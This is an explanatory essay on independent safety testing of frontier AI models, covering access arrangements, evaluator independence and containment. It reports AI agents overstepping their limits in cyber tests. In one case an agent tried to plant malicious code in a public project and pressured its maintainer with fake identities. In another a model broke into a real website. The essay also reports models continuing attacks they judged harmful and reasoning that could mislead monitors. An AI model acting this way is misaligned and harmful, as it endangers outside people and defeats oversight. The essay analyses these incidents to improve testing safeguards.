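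Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI. Their Access–Risk Matrix lists types of access, such as querying a model, reading or changing its internals, and seeing its training data. For each type, it rates the severity of seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen logins, and access that stays active after the work has ended. The report suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

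The matrix draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get to its models, supported the project. That doesn't make the framework wrong, but most of the seven risks concern the developer's property. The report mentions models that misbehave by themselves but concentrates on risks that people cause or enable.

The levels have a similar limitation. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model without refusals as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the model's output. This access reveals few of the developer's secrets, but the model could do a lot of harm to other people if it can also use tools and the internet.

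### How testers get in

Most evaluators of unreleased models need an invitation or a contract from the developer. A researcher with neither can apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that offer defenders models with fewer refusals, but those programmes are for security work and don't entitle applicants to an early version of a model.

Governments have little power to demand access to models. AISI can't legally compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The American arrangements are also voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed its testing framework in early August. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit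 to giving independent evaluators adequate access, though the developer still usually decides which evaluators to use.

AISI's access became less reliable in September. The White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI got its access back after 17 days, which is longer than some evaluations last.

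### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

People who test a public product for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, even if they want to report what they find. The company could close their accounts or sue them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed rules on protecting users and reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. To keep the promise on accounts, companies could let universities vet applicants or offer a proper appeal against suspensions.

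OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some work on model safety, although the scope was unclear. The full proposal doesn't appear to have become an industry standard. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues, drawing partly on Longpre's work, wrote that companies' policies varied widely and that tight restrictions still limited where and how independent researchers could test.

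A safe harbour would require little of developers and would help researchers no company has invited. But it wouldn't give them an unreleased model or let them switch off its safeguards. It would also bind only the company that made the promise. If a researcher's agent broke into someone else's website, the site's owner could still sue, and the researcher might still have broken computer misuse law.

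### Companies that choose their own examiners

A company that picks its own evaluators could choose lenient ones, or stop inviting an organisation whose findings embarrassed it. This gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

AISI's published work is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. In August, AISI publicly described Mythos 5's misconduct. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI depends on companies for access but is funded by the government. A private evaluator that relies on developers' contracts for income might find it harder to publish such results.

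However, Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI first. This came about five weeks after AISI disclosed the July incident. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was retaliating. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, and the two organisations later shared findings from their investigations. But the episode shows how easily a developer can release a model without first giving it to an outside tester.

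Developers also control much of the evidence. OpenAI once told METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was better than nothing, but METR couldn't check it without seeing those results.

Involving an outsider can improve a company's own work. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts and finding three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

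Letting governments choose the testers wouldn't remove the conflict entirely, since the White House kept models from a competent tester for reasons unrelated to competence. A neutral board like the one proposed in 2021 might do better if it chose testers from a published list and guaranteed their right to report what they found. Developers could still object to a tester with poor security, but would have to give a reason.

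### AISI's July test

AISI tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In July it compared two ranges by running seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, both choices were common in such tests.

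In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run.

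AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they didn't break out of their test environment. AISI had no controls on what they could do with the connection and no live monitoring designed for the test. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

The instructions also didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet, though they listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits. In some runs, a configuration mistake made the task appear impossible within the rules. This probably encouraged agents to look for other routes, but some went out of bounds even when they had correct instructions.

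AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases an attack failed only because people like these were vigilant. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

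AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it described the changes it had made by 1 October, when it was able to resume most testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs tests. Several of its teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency.

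### The wrong website

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the AISI incident on 4 August, along with a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI. AISI had connected its agents to the internet deliberately, but Irregular had done so by accident.

Irregular had told OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment, and had said they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access anyway. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found login details and used them to operate the site.

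Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards to the environment and began writing guidance for other evaluators. OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and the lowering of safeguards for outside tests, and how testers should monitor a model, stop it and report incidents.

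All four incidents Anthropic found took place in tests that one partner had built, and in each case Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Meta also disclosed in August that a testing mistake had connected a model to the internet and that the model had exploited a flaw at another company.

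In *AI agents went rogue again* (Scientific American, 2026), Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. He seems right about the failure these tests shared, but monitoring alone may be too slow. If an agent needs only a few seconds to break into a website, blocking the connection can prevent the damage, while a person who sees an alert can only limit it.

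### Whether the model knew

One possible explanation of the AISI incident is that Mythos 5 mistook real people for characters in the exercise, as it sometimes stated. This would be reassuring, because clearer instructions might then be enough to prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, published in October.

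During a long task, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack on the open-source project and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

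With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 pieces added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Of the seven the researchers compared, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

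These were simulations, and the instruction not to attack appeared in the model's summary, not in the original request, where a user would normally put it, so the results don't show how often a model would ignore a clear order in ordinary use. But they make it unlikely that a simple misunderstanding explains the whole incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's investigation, reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, which is a more dependable fix than a better prompt.

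Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. This kind of reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads what a model writes to itself, because the model describes the attack as harmless, whether or not it believes that. Monitors therefore need to check where the model is connecting and what it is doing there.

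### Vetting the tester and containing the model

Better vetting wouldn't have prevented any of this. AISI would pass any reasonable test of identity, institution or project, because it is a government body with a legitimate purpose, qualified staff and the developers' permission to switch off their filters. Choosing a trustworthy tester reduces the risk that a person will misuse a model or pass on what they learn, but it doesn't affect what the model does once it is running.

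If a test environment has no route to the outside world, neither an agent nor a dishonest tester can use it to attack a hospital. But containment can't stop a tester from remembering dangerous answers and using them later, so developers still need to vet testers.

Testers also can't assume that such behaviour is too rare to affect them. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs at AISI. If a small group repeated the test 10 times under the same conditions and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.79^10, or about 90%. AISI's runs weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents used. The rate also depends heavily on the model and the task. Anthropic's first search found only three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. But a group testing a new model doesn't know in advance what the rate will be.

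### Secure facilities and small research groups

The case for secure test facilities is that they don't depend on the model behaving well. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give the agent logins that expire quickly, and practise shutting everything down.

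Containment can make tests less realistic. AISI examined GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, where another AI model generated the results of its actions. This setup couldn't harm anyone outside, but Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of part of their investigation because it recognised the simulations too often. A model that detects a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse because nothing is at stake. Evaluators may sometimes need a limited connection to real services to get useful results, with each destination approved in advance.

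Requiring secure facilities would also put small research groups at a disadvantage. There is little public evidence of how much such a facility costs, but AISI needed several teams, help from a national cybersecurity agency and nearly two months to complete the first phase of its improvements. A university group of five people couldn't do the same. If developers required every tester to have a secure facility, they would exclude many independent researchers and leave the work to governments and a few companies. This would also worsen the conflict of interest, because there would be fewer testers to choose from.

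Foreign groups that have to test a model on a developer's premises also need visas and travel money. An order like the one in June on Anthropic's models could bar them no matter how secure the facility is.

The strictest requirements should apply only to the most hazardous tests. An agent that has hacking tools, lowered safeguards and any possible route to the internet needs strong containment. Studying a model's internal activity, or questioning a model that has no tools, doesn't require the same containment, although the model's answers may still be sensitive.

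Small groups could share a facility for the hazardous tests. They would submit a test, and trained staff would run it and return the results, much as Shevlane suggested for research on private models. An independent body should operate the facility, because a developer that ran it could see the tests in advance and train its model to pass them. Having facilities in several countries would make it harder for one government to deny everyone else access.

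Shared software would reduce the cost too. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that government support for Inspect would make it cheaper for new firms to enter the field. AISI could build its new network controls and monitoring into Inspect so that small groups get them by default.

None of this is mandatory for now. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. But developers can set their own conditions for letting a tester switch off the safeguards. They could start by asking where the model will run, what it can connect to and who can stop it, as well as who the tester is.
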